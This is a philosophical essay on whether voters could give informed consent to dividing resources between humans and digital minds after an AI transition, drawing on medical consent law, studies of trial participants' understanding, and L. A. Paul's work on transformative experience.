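# Informed consent to an AI transition that humans cannot fully understand

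## What informed consent requires and how much people understand when they give it

Informed consent is the permission that a competent person gives after learning the material facts, understanding them well enough, and deciding without pressure or manipulation. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol anyone in a trial. The idea took its present form in hospitals and courtrooms during the twentieth century, for decisions about one patient and a procedure that someone at the hospital has usually performed before.

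Advanced AI could put a much larger decision before people. Suppose it creates enormous wealth, and large numbers of digital minds come into being, which run on computer hardware and may have experiences and interests of their own. Some might be what the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. A public body then asks adult humans to approve a division of resources between people and digital minds. No voter can picture the resulting world, and most of what voters know about it comes from AI advisers more capable than they are. If they vote yes, have they given informed consent?

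Even if we have settled who may vote and how many votes decide, we still have to ask whether the people who voted yes gave informed and free consent.

A medical standard of consent may not suit every public decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the philosopher Nir Eyal points out that governments change traffic rules, and so change how many people die on the roads, without asking each citizen. But he also writes that the need for robust consent grows with the risk, the impact on a person's life, how contested the values at stake are, and how conflicted and unsupervised the person asking is. A lasting division of resources with a new kind of mind would rank high on most of these. If the people who carry out the division plan to cite the vote as their justification, it also matters how far the vote reflected informed consent.

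### The elements and where they came from

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), a review for the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, divides informed consent into five elements. Capacity, or competence, is the ability to take in the information and decide. Disclosure is what the person asking for consent must tell the person giving it. Understanding means comprehending the information and seeing how it applies to oneself. Voluntariness means that nobody has forced the choice. The fifth element is the decision itself. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* gives a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which adds a recommendation from the professional and splits the last step into deciding on a plan and authorising it. This distinction is useful for a vote, because someone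 can conclude that a proposal is the best on offer without giving anyone permission to carry it out.

These requirements are recent. Hippocratic doctors concealed most things from their patients as a matter of duty. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also required that the subject comprehend enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision".

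The phrase "informed consent" entered medical law ten years later, in a California appeal court's opinion in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, according to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*. The court reversed a malpractice verdict for Martin Salgo because of legal errors. Until then, doctors had only to reveal the nature of a procedure. The legal scholar Jay Katz, quoted in the LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, dates informed consent litigation from *Salgo* because the court seemed to accept that doctors could also be liable for withholding other important information.

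That left open how much a doctor had to tell, and who decided. Most American courts required doctors to tell patients what doctors usually told them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended an operation on the spine and, by Canterbury's account, mentioned no hazard. When Canterbury's mother asked whether it was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". A day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that paralysis could follow about one per cent of such operations, and that telling patients so was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed.

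The judges sent the case back for a jury to decide. They wrote that a patient's dependence on the doctor for information is "well-nigh abject", so the profession could not be left to set the limits of its own duty to inform. Under their test, a doctor must disclose any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant in deciding. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will happen without treatment. The judges did not require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can go through every remote risk.

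The opinion also addresses how to judge consent after the fact. When an injured patient says at trial that he would have refused the operation, his answer is little more than a guess, coloured by the injury. So the judges preferred to ask what a prudent person in his position would have decided. The same problem would arise if someone asked voters, twenty years into a new economic order, whether they would have agreed to it had they known.

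The UK Supreme Court took a similar line in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Pregnant women with insulin-dependent diabetes, like Mrs Montgomery, run a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention this. She told the court that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he suffered a catastrophic injury from lack of oxygen. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed adopted the materiality test and widened it, so that a doctor must also disclose a risk if she knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. They added that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting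 a signature. Lady Hale agreed, and observed that Dr McLellan's reason seemed to be a view that vaginal birth was morally preferable rather than a purely medical judgment.

An adviser who leaves out a fact because people would act on it has made the decision for them, however good the motive.

### How much understanding is enough

Courts mostly regulate what doctors say. What has to happen in the patient's head is harder to regulate, and philosophers disagree about it.

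In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of the term. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives permission with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. The second is "effective" consent, which is permission that satisfies the rules of an institution such as a hospital or a legal system. Either can occur without the other. A patient who signs a form unread has given effective consent if the hospital requires only a signature, but she has not autonomously authorised the operation. A sixteen-year-old may fully understand an operation and willingly agree to it, but her signature may still have no legal force.

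"Substantial" understanding need not be complete, since nobody grasps every consequence of an operation or a mortgage. Faden and Beauchamp ask that people understand that they are authorising something and what it is. A patient can meet this standard without knowing how an anaesthetic works, but not if she thinks the surgeon is only going to examine her.

On this view, a lawful vote would count as effective consent, but it would not show whether the voters had authorised the division of resources. The patient who signs without reading may reasonably be trusting her doctor, in which case she has authorised the doctor to choose. Voters who follow an AI adviser's recommendation without understanding the proposal would likewise have handed over the choice, and it would be a mistake to say they had approved the result.

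The philosophers Manson and O'Neill ask for less in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a waiver, a communication by which someone sets aside particular rights or obligations in a controlled way. A patient who consents to surgery, for example, permits a particular surgeon to perform a particular operation that would otherwise be prohibited, and keeps every other protection. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that making it more specific does not always make it ethically better. As Eyal reports their position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not every patient has to absorb every risk, and it is enough for restoring trust and deterring abuse that people can easily get the information if they suspect something is wrong.

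The waiver account makes the vote look more manageable. Voters would have to know which claims they were giving up (a claim to more than a certain share of new wealth, say), in whose favour, and what they would keep. They would not have to imagine daily life beside digital minds. Most adults could plausibly understand that much. But a waiver is easy to understand only when people have some idea what the waived claim is worth. A surgical patient knows roughly what it is like to be cut, whereas someone who gives up a claim on resources that do not exist yet, for uses nobody has thought of, may understand every word of the ballot paper and still have very little idea what she has given away.

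Eyal raises a different objection to the view that consent exists only to prevent abuse. If a doctor explains a serious risk very well and the patient still misunderstands it, most people think the doctor should try again. Preventing abuse does not easily explain why, since nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Some philosophers accept that consent can be valid without understanding, provided people have had a fair opportunity to understand. That seems right for a patient who could have read the leaflet and did not bother, but it is much less persuasive when nobody could have understood the leaflet. Others, including the bioethicists Keren and Lev, hold that consent is valid as long as the person knows she understands poorly and withholds judgement accordingly. This idea is more promising for decisions about the far future, because people can recognise the limits of their understanding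 even when they cannot understand the subject itself.

People may also decline information. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges accepted that a patient can choose not to hear about the risks, much as she can ignore the leaflet in a box of pills, and the doctor then need not discuss them. The usual justification is that informed consent is a right the patient has no duty to exercise. But bioethicists tend to disapprove of waivers that let the doctor do whatever he or she thinks best. They are more comfortable with waivers the patient can take back by asking to hear more, and Eyal suggests that some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, may not be waivable at all.

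A voter's refusal to read the projections is harder to excuse than a patient's refusal to hear the odds. The patient risks her own body, and her doctor still knows the odds. The voter helps make a decision that binds everyone else, including the people who voted no. If most voters decline to read the projections, the electorate has approved something that most of its members have not examined.

### What people understand in practice

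Medical researchers have tested for decades whether people meet the understanding condition, mostly by asking clinical trial participants what they think they agreed to. Tam and colleagues pooled 103 such studies, covering 135 groups of participants. In their results, randomisation means that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

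| What the participant understood | Share who did | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| That this was research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
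| Alternative treatment after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

People were most likely to understand that they could refuse to take part or leave, and least likely to understand how the trial worked. Two-thirds counted as understanding the risks, but barely more than half could name one. Fewer people understood the study's purpose or their freedom to withdraw when tested with open questions, which they had to answer in their own words. Critically ill patients and those with less education also understood some items less well.

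Participants' understanding had not improved in thirty years. Tam and colleagues offer four possible explanations: understanding may have reached its limit, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may be too limited to show a real gain. The studies varied widely, so the averages are rough. Still, an earlier review of surgery and trials had found that only about half of participants understood all the components of their consent.

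*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a newer and narrower review, is no more reassuring. It included only studies that tested knowledge with a published questionnaire, of which there were 14. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10 per cent in one study to 96 per cent in another. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants and 21 per cent of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. The most troubling result suggests that people's sense of being informed is a poor guide to whether they are. In a group of rheumatology patients in Argentina, 51.4 per cent rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14.3 per cent had a high level of knowledge when tested.

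People can understand the benefits of taking part in a study without understanding that they can withdraw. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports on participants in a malnutrition survey in conflict-affected western Ethiopia. Three-quarters understood the benefits of enrolling, but only 27 per cent understood that they could withdraw, and only 26.3 per cent understood that the survey was research.

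Some research participants know the facts about a trial but don't apply them to themselves. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named patients' failure to appreciate the difference between research and treatment the "therapeutic misconception". A doctor chooses what is best for the patient, whereas a trial assigns treatments by a protocol to learn something for the benefit of later patients. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, includes the case of a college-educated woman of 25 in a trial of two drugs and a placebo. She described the three groups accurately and knew that the assignment was random. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She could define "random" correctly, but after wondering aloud whether it applied to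 the study she was in, she concluded that it did not.

Her mistake was common. Appelbaum's group surveyed 88 people in psychiatric research and reported in 1987 that 60 per cent did not know that assignment was random and 40 per cent expected it to follow their clinical needs. Critics suspected that psychiatric illness was to blame, so Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004), in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*, looked at how common the mistake was in trials of all kinds. Their team had interviewed 225 people in 44 trials, most of them outside psychiatry. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* reports that 31 per cent were wrong about how far the trial would tailor treatment to them, 51 per cent had unreasonable beliefs about the benefits, and 62 per cent made at least one of these mistakes. The rate depends on what counts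 as a misconception, and Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, complained that researchers had never agreed on a definition.

Trust seems to be part of the cause. A health professional interviewed for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* recalled patients who agreed to a randomised trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" They had heard the explanation but fitted it into what they already believed about doctors.

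Better explanation helps. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, a 2017 experiment, Appelbaum and other researchers showed half of 154 patients a video about why trials use chance and placebos, before the usual consent procedure for a hypothetical trial. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the patients who saw the video averaged 24.9, still well above the minimum, and the rest averaged 30.9. The two groups were about equally willing to take part, which should reassure anyone who fears that candour will make people less likely to agree.

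### Where that leaves the bar

Valid consent cannot require a complete grasp of every element. By that standard, a large share of trial participants over thirty years did not give valid consent, and voters deciding about digital minds could not give it either. But poor understanding among trial participants does not justify accepting it among voters. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska regard the present routines as "ethically questionable, if not explicitly flawed". Trials also have protections that a vote might lack. An ethics committee has usually reviewed the plan, participants can withdraw later, and the investigators themselves understand randomisation.

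It seems defensible for the standard of understanding to depend on what the misunderstanding is about. A trial participant who believes that her doctor will choose her drug has misunderstood the kind of study she joined, which is more serious than forgetting the dosing schedule. A voter would make the equivalent mistake by taking a permanent division of resources for a budget that the next government could revise. At a minimum, voters would need to understand that their vote authorises the division, which claims they are giving up, whether they can ever take them back, who stands to gain, and how much of the forecast relies on advice that no human has checked. Somebody would have to test their understanding with open questions, given how poorly the Argentine patients judged their own knowledge.

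### Four ways of not understanding

The investigators could in principle have corrected the trial participants' mistakes by explaining the trial again, because they knew how it worked. A division of resources with digital minds would leave different kinds of gaps in people's understanding that no investigator could fill.

The most familiar gap in understanding is not knowing the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* discusses the work of the bioethicists Horng and Grady, who use the term "therapeutic misestimation" for cases where a participant badly misjudges the chance of benefit or harm. How much this matters depends on the person. Underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips is a much worse mistake for a violinist than for most people. When nobody knows the odds because the science is young, bioethicists generally accept that people can still consent,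 provided someone tells them the odds are unknown. Voters might likewise not know how many digital minds there will be or how fast the economy will grow. They can understand each possible outcome and lack only the probabilities.

A person can also know every statistic about an outcome without knowing what living through it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. A patient considering an unfamiliar operation can at least talk to someone who has had it, but nobody has lived in a society where most minds are digital.

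The person's values may also change. Consider a woman who wants to sign a fully enforceable contract to carry a child for someone else and hand it over at birth, whatever she feels by then. She may understand every clause and even have been pregnant before, but she cannot consult the person she will be in nine months, who may love the child and want to revoke the agreement. This is one reason for refusing to enforce such contracts. Paul calls an experience that changes someone's core values or preferences "personally transformative". Years among digital minds might have that effect on voters, who could come to think they had been far too stingy or far too generous. More information on the day of the vote would not tell them which of their two sets of values should count.

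The last kind of gap is the hardest for the person who has it to notice. A landowner in 1700, asked by a visitor from the future to sign away the radio frequencies above his fields, would have no concept of a radio wave. Even a perfectly honest explanation would not help much, because every term in it would depend on other terms he also lacked. Keren and Lev's advice, to know that one's comprehension is poor and withhold judgement, works best for someone who can say what is missing. The woman in Appelbaum's interview could at least have asked, "Is it by chance?", but the landowner would not know what to ask. If he signed, he would be agreeing to the visitor's paraphrase, perhaps "a right to the air", and his consent could be no more informed than that paraphrase allowed.

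## Paul's vampire and the choice to have a child

Philosophers have studied unimaginable experiences and changing values mostly in private decisions. Much of the discussion goes back to Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which asks whether someone facing such an experience can choose rationally. Whether she can consent is a different question, since people can validly consent to foolish things. But choosing rationally and consenting both require some grasp of the consequences. Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, also titled *Transformative Experience*, describes a dispute among medical ethicists over whether patients can give informed consent to treatments that may change their outlook.

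Paul tells her best-known story in *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. A woman has a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would make her immortal, strong and elegant, and she could never change back. She would sleep in a coffin and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends, who used to live and think much as she does, have already accepted the bite. They love being vampires, but tell her they cannot explain why to a mere human. She must decide whether to join them.

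### Why the usual calculation fails

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, gives the full argument using the case of a couple deciding whether to have a first child. She begins with the ordinary account of rational choice, in which the chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with a $100 bet that has an even chance of winning $105. Its expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so someone who maximises expected value will take it. Real people can work with rough figures.

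In deciding whether to have a child, the couple picture what it would be like to have one of their own, and much of the value they are trying to estimate lies in that experience. Paul calls this part subjective value. She acknowledges that a child also affects other people and the environment, but she sets those effects aside because modern couples mostly treat the decision as personal.

To show why the couple cannot estimate the subjective value, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. David Lewis had similarly argued in "What Experience Teaches" that nobody can learn the taste of Vegemite from lessons. Paul adds that before she leaves, Mary does not know whether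 red will thrill or terrify her, so she cannot know what seeing it would be worth to her. According to Paul, a childless person is in the same position. Looking after a niece teaches her how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to carry, bear and raise a child of her own.

So the couple cannot assign a value to one of the main outcomes. They don't know what having a child would be like, so they cannot rationally decide for or against it on that basis. A guess might turn out to be right, but they would have had no evidence for it.

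Decision theorists have rules for people who lack probabilities. A cautious diner can use "maximin", which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and order the steak. A bolder one can use "maximax", which picks the option with the best possible outcome, and try the octopus. Paul argues that neither rule helps here because both require knowing the values of the outcomes, and someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite cannot say how bad the worst mouthful would be. The couple cannot fall back on the values they do know either, because the experience of parenthood might be so good or so bad that it would "swamp" everything else.

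The second difficulty is that the chooser's preferences may change. The woman judges the decision as a human before the bite and as a vampire afterwards. Paul asks which judgement should settle who she becomes. Paul's later chapter *Who Will I Become?* describes the change more starkly, as replacing one's current self with a different one.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already worried about changes of this kind. *Big Decisions* (2006) suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She called a deliberate, life-changing choice "opting". In *Opting*, a summary she wrote in the mid-1980s, she contrasted it with converting and with drifting, in which events carry a person along. Someone who opts changes the beliefs and desires she would need to reason from, and she cannot go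 back. Edward VIII did this when he gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Ullmann-Margalit thought that people had to make such decisions without the usual reasons, but that they could still go about them reasonably. A couple might live together before marrying, for example, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves them a way out.

Paul objects only to choosing whether to have a child on the basis of what parenthood would be like. She does not think that having children or remaining childless is itself irrational. A farmer who needs more workers, or a king who needs an heir, can choose rationally on those grounds. Villiger traces the problem to three assumptions: that decision theory describes how people should deliberate, that felt experience matters a great deal in these choices, and that people must assess that experience by imagining it.

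Economists often reject the assumption about deliberation. They count a choice as rational if the chooser's preferences are consistent, regardless of how she deliberated. This removes the puzzle about rationality but does not help with consent, because a person can have consistent preferences about something she does not understand.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution is for the woman to ask instead whether she wants to discover what being a vampire is like and who she would become, whether or not it turns out well. She can answer that question before she is bitten. The proposal is attractive as a basis for consent because someone who accepts the bite out of curiosity knows what she is accepting, namely an unknown experience.

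Few philosophers have found this satisfactory, and Villiger collects their objections. If being a vampire could be awful enough to outweigh every other value, it could also outweigh the value of finding out what it is like. It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If the value lies in the experience of discovering, the chooser cannot assess it beforehand, and if it lies elsewhere, the experience might outweigh it too. Finally, a wish for discovery gives no guidance when both options are transformative because, as the philosopher Agnes Callard argues, someone who wants revelation for its own sake has no way to rank one revelation above another.

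The last objection matters a great deal for a public vote. Paul's human can decline the bite and live much as before, but voters who rejected a division of resources might still live through enormous changes, because the wealth and the digital minds would exist under some other arrangement. The voters would be choosing between two unfamiliar futures, and curiosity would be a reason to choose either one.

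Curiosity also seems a poor reason for decisions that affect other people. A couple who had a baby mainly to find out what parenthood was like would be overlooking the baby's interests. Paul might answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that this is a moral complaint and applies equally to couples who choose out of self-interest. That is a fair defence of her theory of rational choice, but people would still have reason to worry if their neighbours voted for a permanent settlement out of curiosity.

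### What earlier choosers can tell

Most critics think Paul gave up on the ordinary calculation too soon. Paul argues that because a woman who has never had a child does not know what the experience is like, she cannot rationally judge its value. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. Most people do not know what a year in solitary confinement is like, but they can tell that it would be bad.

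Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a funfair attraction that gives visitors an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would like it, and entry is free. Testimony is useful even when people disagree. If half the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think she is equally likely to have either reaction, and whether she takes a bite can depend on her attitude to risk.

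People can also learn about an experience from the behaviour of those having it. Anyone watching a dog chase a seagull along a beach can see that it is enjoying itself, even without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Few experiences are wholly new, so people can also judge from similar ones. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce has reason to avoid Vegemite. In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy moves Mary into a pink room, where she can learn a good deal about what it would be like to see red. Krishnamurthy argues that most prospective parents are in the pink room, because they have held babies and cared for people who needed them. If Paul replies that one's own child is unique, Krishnamurthy answers that every bowl of chocolate ice cream is unique too, since it is eaten on a particular day and in a particular mood, yet people predict quite well whether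 they will enjoy it.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, offers herself as a counterexample. She had a sister seven years younger and a close friend who became a mother first, and when she had a child, loving it felt much as she had imagined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied that motherhood may not have been transformative for Harman, because she had already had the relevant experience. This reply is consistent, but it means that whether an experience is transformative depends on each person's history. Nobody could then say in advance that parenthood, or life among digital minds, would be transformative for everyone.

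Paul's other answer is that relying on testimony makes a choice inauthentic. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because the statistics show that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and his co-authors disagree, because they think Anne has changed her mind, on new evidence, about what will satisfy her own preferences.

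They seem to be right about consent. A patient who has never had heart surgery relies on what surgeons and former patients report, and nobody thinks her consent is defective because she failed to imagine what the operation would be like. Villiger explains that Paul herself makes an exception for heroin, accepting that a person can authentically refuse it without knowing what it is like, because science predicts the long-term result so reliably. The dispute is then largely about how good the evidence has to be.

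The evidence on parenthood is poor, even though so many people have had children. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, while people who never had children report about the same level as parents whose children have left home. Another study found higher satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Harman doubts that such surveys measure what makes parenthood worthwhile, which may be a sense of meaning more than everyday happiness.

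Harman also explains why sincere testimony can mislead. A mother may reasonably be glad she had her child, even if her life would have gone better without one, because she loves a particular person who would not otherwise exist. Someone who grew up deaf may be glad of it because it made her who she is. Neither woman's gladness shows which life would have been better. Harman thinks listeners can often detect this problem by asking people why they value their lives as they do, and that testimony is still a reasonable guide in general. Her method should work well between friends, but it would work less well with the vampires, who say they cannot explain themselves to humans and who acquired their standards from the bite they recommend.

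A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which Villiger discusses, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That counts against the idea that transformative choices pose a special problem, but people may still predict both badly. Healthy people asked to imagine living with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently predict lower wellbeing than people with those conditions report.

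### Reasons that do not depend on how it feels

People care about some things regardless of what those things are like to experience. In Krishnamurthy's example, one of the last two members of a dying culture believes that she has a duty to keep it alive. She can decide to have a child for that reason and be indifferent to whether she will enjoy motherhood. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson say that Paul's argument troubles only "texture fetishists", people for whom the value of an outcome depends very largely on what it is like to experience. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli found in an empirical study that subjective value played only a minor role in decisions.

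Much of what voters would want to know about a division of resources is of this kind. They could ask whether they would keep their homes, whether the law would protect them, and whether the shares were fair. They could understand the answers without being able to imagine daily life in the new society. Nathaniel Sharadin (2015) makes a related point about prospective parents, who can expect less sleep and less money and already know roughly how both feel. He holds that reasonable expectations like these are enough for a rational decision.

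Sometimes a person's present situation is bad enough to justify choosing an unknown alternative. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon argues that a trans person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide can rationally choose to transition without knowing what it will be like. A voter who cannot afford medicine might reason the same way about a guaranteed minimum, the share of resources promised to humans whatever happens to the rest.

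Paul's answer is that the unknown value of what a life would be like to live can swamp everything we do know about it, and Villiger has defended this answer. A life might be safe, prosperous and fair, yet miserable to live. How much this should worry people depends on how bad the unknown part could plausibly be and whether they could leave. Someone who moves abroad for a better salary takes the same gamble, but she can usually move home again. If the settlement reached in an AI transition were permanent, a guaranteed income would be a much weaker reason to accept a life that nobody had tried.

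### Weighing present values against future ones

Suppose that testimony is plentiful and that the woman knows exactly how she would feel as a vampire. She still has to decide whether to go by her present values or by the ones she would acquire.

Richard Pettigrew has the most developed answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats uncertainty about future preferences much like any other uncertainty. If 95 per cent of new parents came to wish they were childless, a prospective parent should think it 95 per cent likely that she would too. He then scores each option by a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves, and says she should choose the option with the highest score.

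A small example, which leaves past selves out, shows how this works. By her present values the woman gives 6 to staying human and 2 to changing. By the values she would have as a vampire, staying human would have been worth 1 and changing is worth 9. Let *w* be the weight on the future values, so that the present values get 1 − *w*. The scores are then:

Staying: 6(1 − *w*) + 1*w* = 6 − 5*w*

Changing: 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*

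| Weight on future values | Staying | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 1/3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Changing scores higher once her future values get more than one third of the weight. Her present self prefers staying by 4 points and her future self prefers changing by 8, so the two options tie when that weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 8).

The calculation can easily include uncertainty. Suppose there is only a 60 per cent chance that the bite would change her values. Her expected future values are then 3 for staying and 6.2 for changing, and changing is the better choice only if the weight exceeds five ninths. Reports from other vampires could help her estimate the chance that her values would change.

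They could not help her decide how much weight to give each self. Surveys cannot measure this weight because it is neither a probability nor the value of an outcome. She cannot choose the weight that produces the best result, because she needs a weight to define "best". Each self also has reason to favour a weight that makes its preferred option win. She might weight each self by the number of years she would live with its values, which would give her future self nearly all the weight if she became a vampire. But counting all years equally is itself a view about what matters, and she may reject it. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he ever loses his ideals. He would give that later self no weight, and this would not be a mistake in calculation.

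Rachael Briggs proposes counting a person's actual preferences, present or future, but not those she merely might have had. Which preferences are actual, however, depends on what she chooses, and each choice brings about most of the preferences that will later support it. If she stays human, the vampire who would have scored the change at 9 never exists, whereas if she changes, that vampire goes on judging for centuries.

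Comparing the scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves. If the vampire's points are worth only a third as much as the human's, her 8-point preference shrinks to about 2.7 and the tipping point rises from one third to three fifths. Pettigrew has a method for making the two scales comparable, but whether it succeeds is disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares choosing for a future self to dividing resources between different people, since both require comparisons between minds that have no access to each other. Paul objects to this comparison because she thinks we should not treat a future self as a stranger whose interests we weigh from outside.

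Pettigrew's model is still useful because it separates what evidence can establish from what the chooser has to decide for herself. A person who knew that she was giving her later self's preferences more than a third of the weight would understand her choice better than most people do. The model also shows how anyone who could shape people's later preferences could make almost any change look justified, by making people like it enough afterwards. If vampires scored their new life at 99 instead of 9, for example, the model would favour changing at any weight above about 4 per cent. A voter who is told that she will love life after an AI transition should therefore ask what would cause her to love it.

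### Getting there by degrees

Callard doubts that people usually leap from one set of values to another. In her account of aspiration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people work towards values that they only partly grasp. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, but she takes a class for what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason based on a good she expects to understand better later. Similarly, prospective parents often read, talk to friends and imagine themselves in the role long before they decide whether to have a child.

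1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes a related reply, that a person can make a transformative change in small steps. Perhaps nobody can rationally and authentically choose to become an astronaut all at once, but a person can choose to attend space camp, then to try the simulator, and so on until she is one. It also reports the view that authenticity is overrated if it means never giving up control, since people in love let others shape their decisions and are often better for it.

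Small steps improve consent only if people can stop. The trainee who hates the simulator can go home, and she has learned something relevant to her next decision. But people can also take a long series of sensible steps and arrive somewhere they never agreed to go, which Ullmann-Margalit called drifting. Agreeing to have coffee with someone, and then dinner, is not agreeing to marry them. If a society handed over control of its resources a little at a time and asked its citizens to approve only the next small transfer, they might understand each transfer without ever voting on the combined result.

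### When nobody has gone first

The replies to Paul that rely on evidence assume that somebody has already made the choice. The woman deciding whether to become a vampire has vampire friends, the Mystery Closet has had thousands of visitors, and a prospective parent can talk to her own mother. The first generation to vote on a division of resources with digital minds would have no earlier generation to ask, and if the decision were irreversible, its own reports would come too late to help it.

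Harman describes a woman called Cecile who cannot imagine being a parent but has an adviser she trusts. He tells her that the vast majority of people with her personality and situation have richer lives as a result of having children. Harman thinks that Cecile can come to know this and rationally act on it. But the adviser knows it because many such people have had children. An AI adviser, however capable, would have to base the equivalent claim about a first transition on theory, simulation or comparison with other events. The claim might be right, but voters would have much less reason to believe it than Cecile has to believe her adviser.

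Better descriptions could still help. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that much of what looks like a barrier to knowledge is just poor imagination. Most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. A good adviser could help voters understand a future economy better by pointing out many such details. Voters could also learn from experiences that partly resemble the transition, as Mary does in the pink room. Industrialisation, mass migration and sudden national wealth can teach them something about lost jobs and new neighbours, but rather less about sharing a world with minds that may vastly outnumber humans.

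The obvious remedy is a trial in which a few towns live under the proposed arrangement for ten years and their residents report back. This would be far better than nothing, and it would follow Ullmann-Margalit's advice to make the change less abrupt and keep a way out. But the volunteers might differ from everyone else. Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, shows why this matters with an invented example. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, voters might not know which of their traits would set them apart from the volunteers, so they could not adjust the trial's results to account for them. The towns would also sit inside the old world, and their residents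 could leave, so what they learned might not hold for people who had nowhere else to go.

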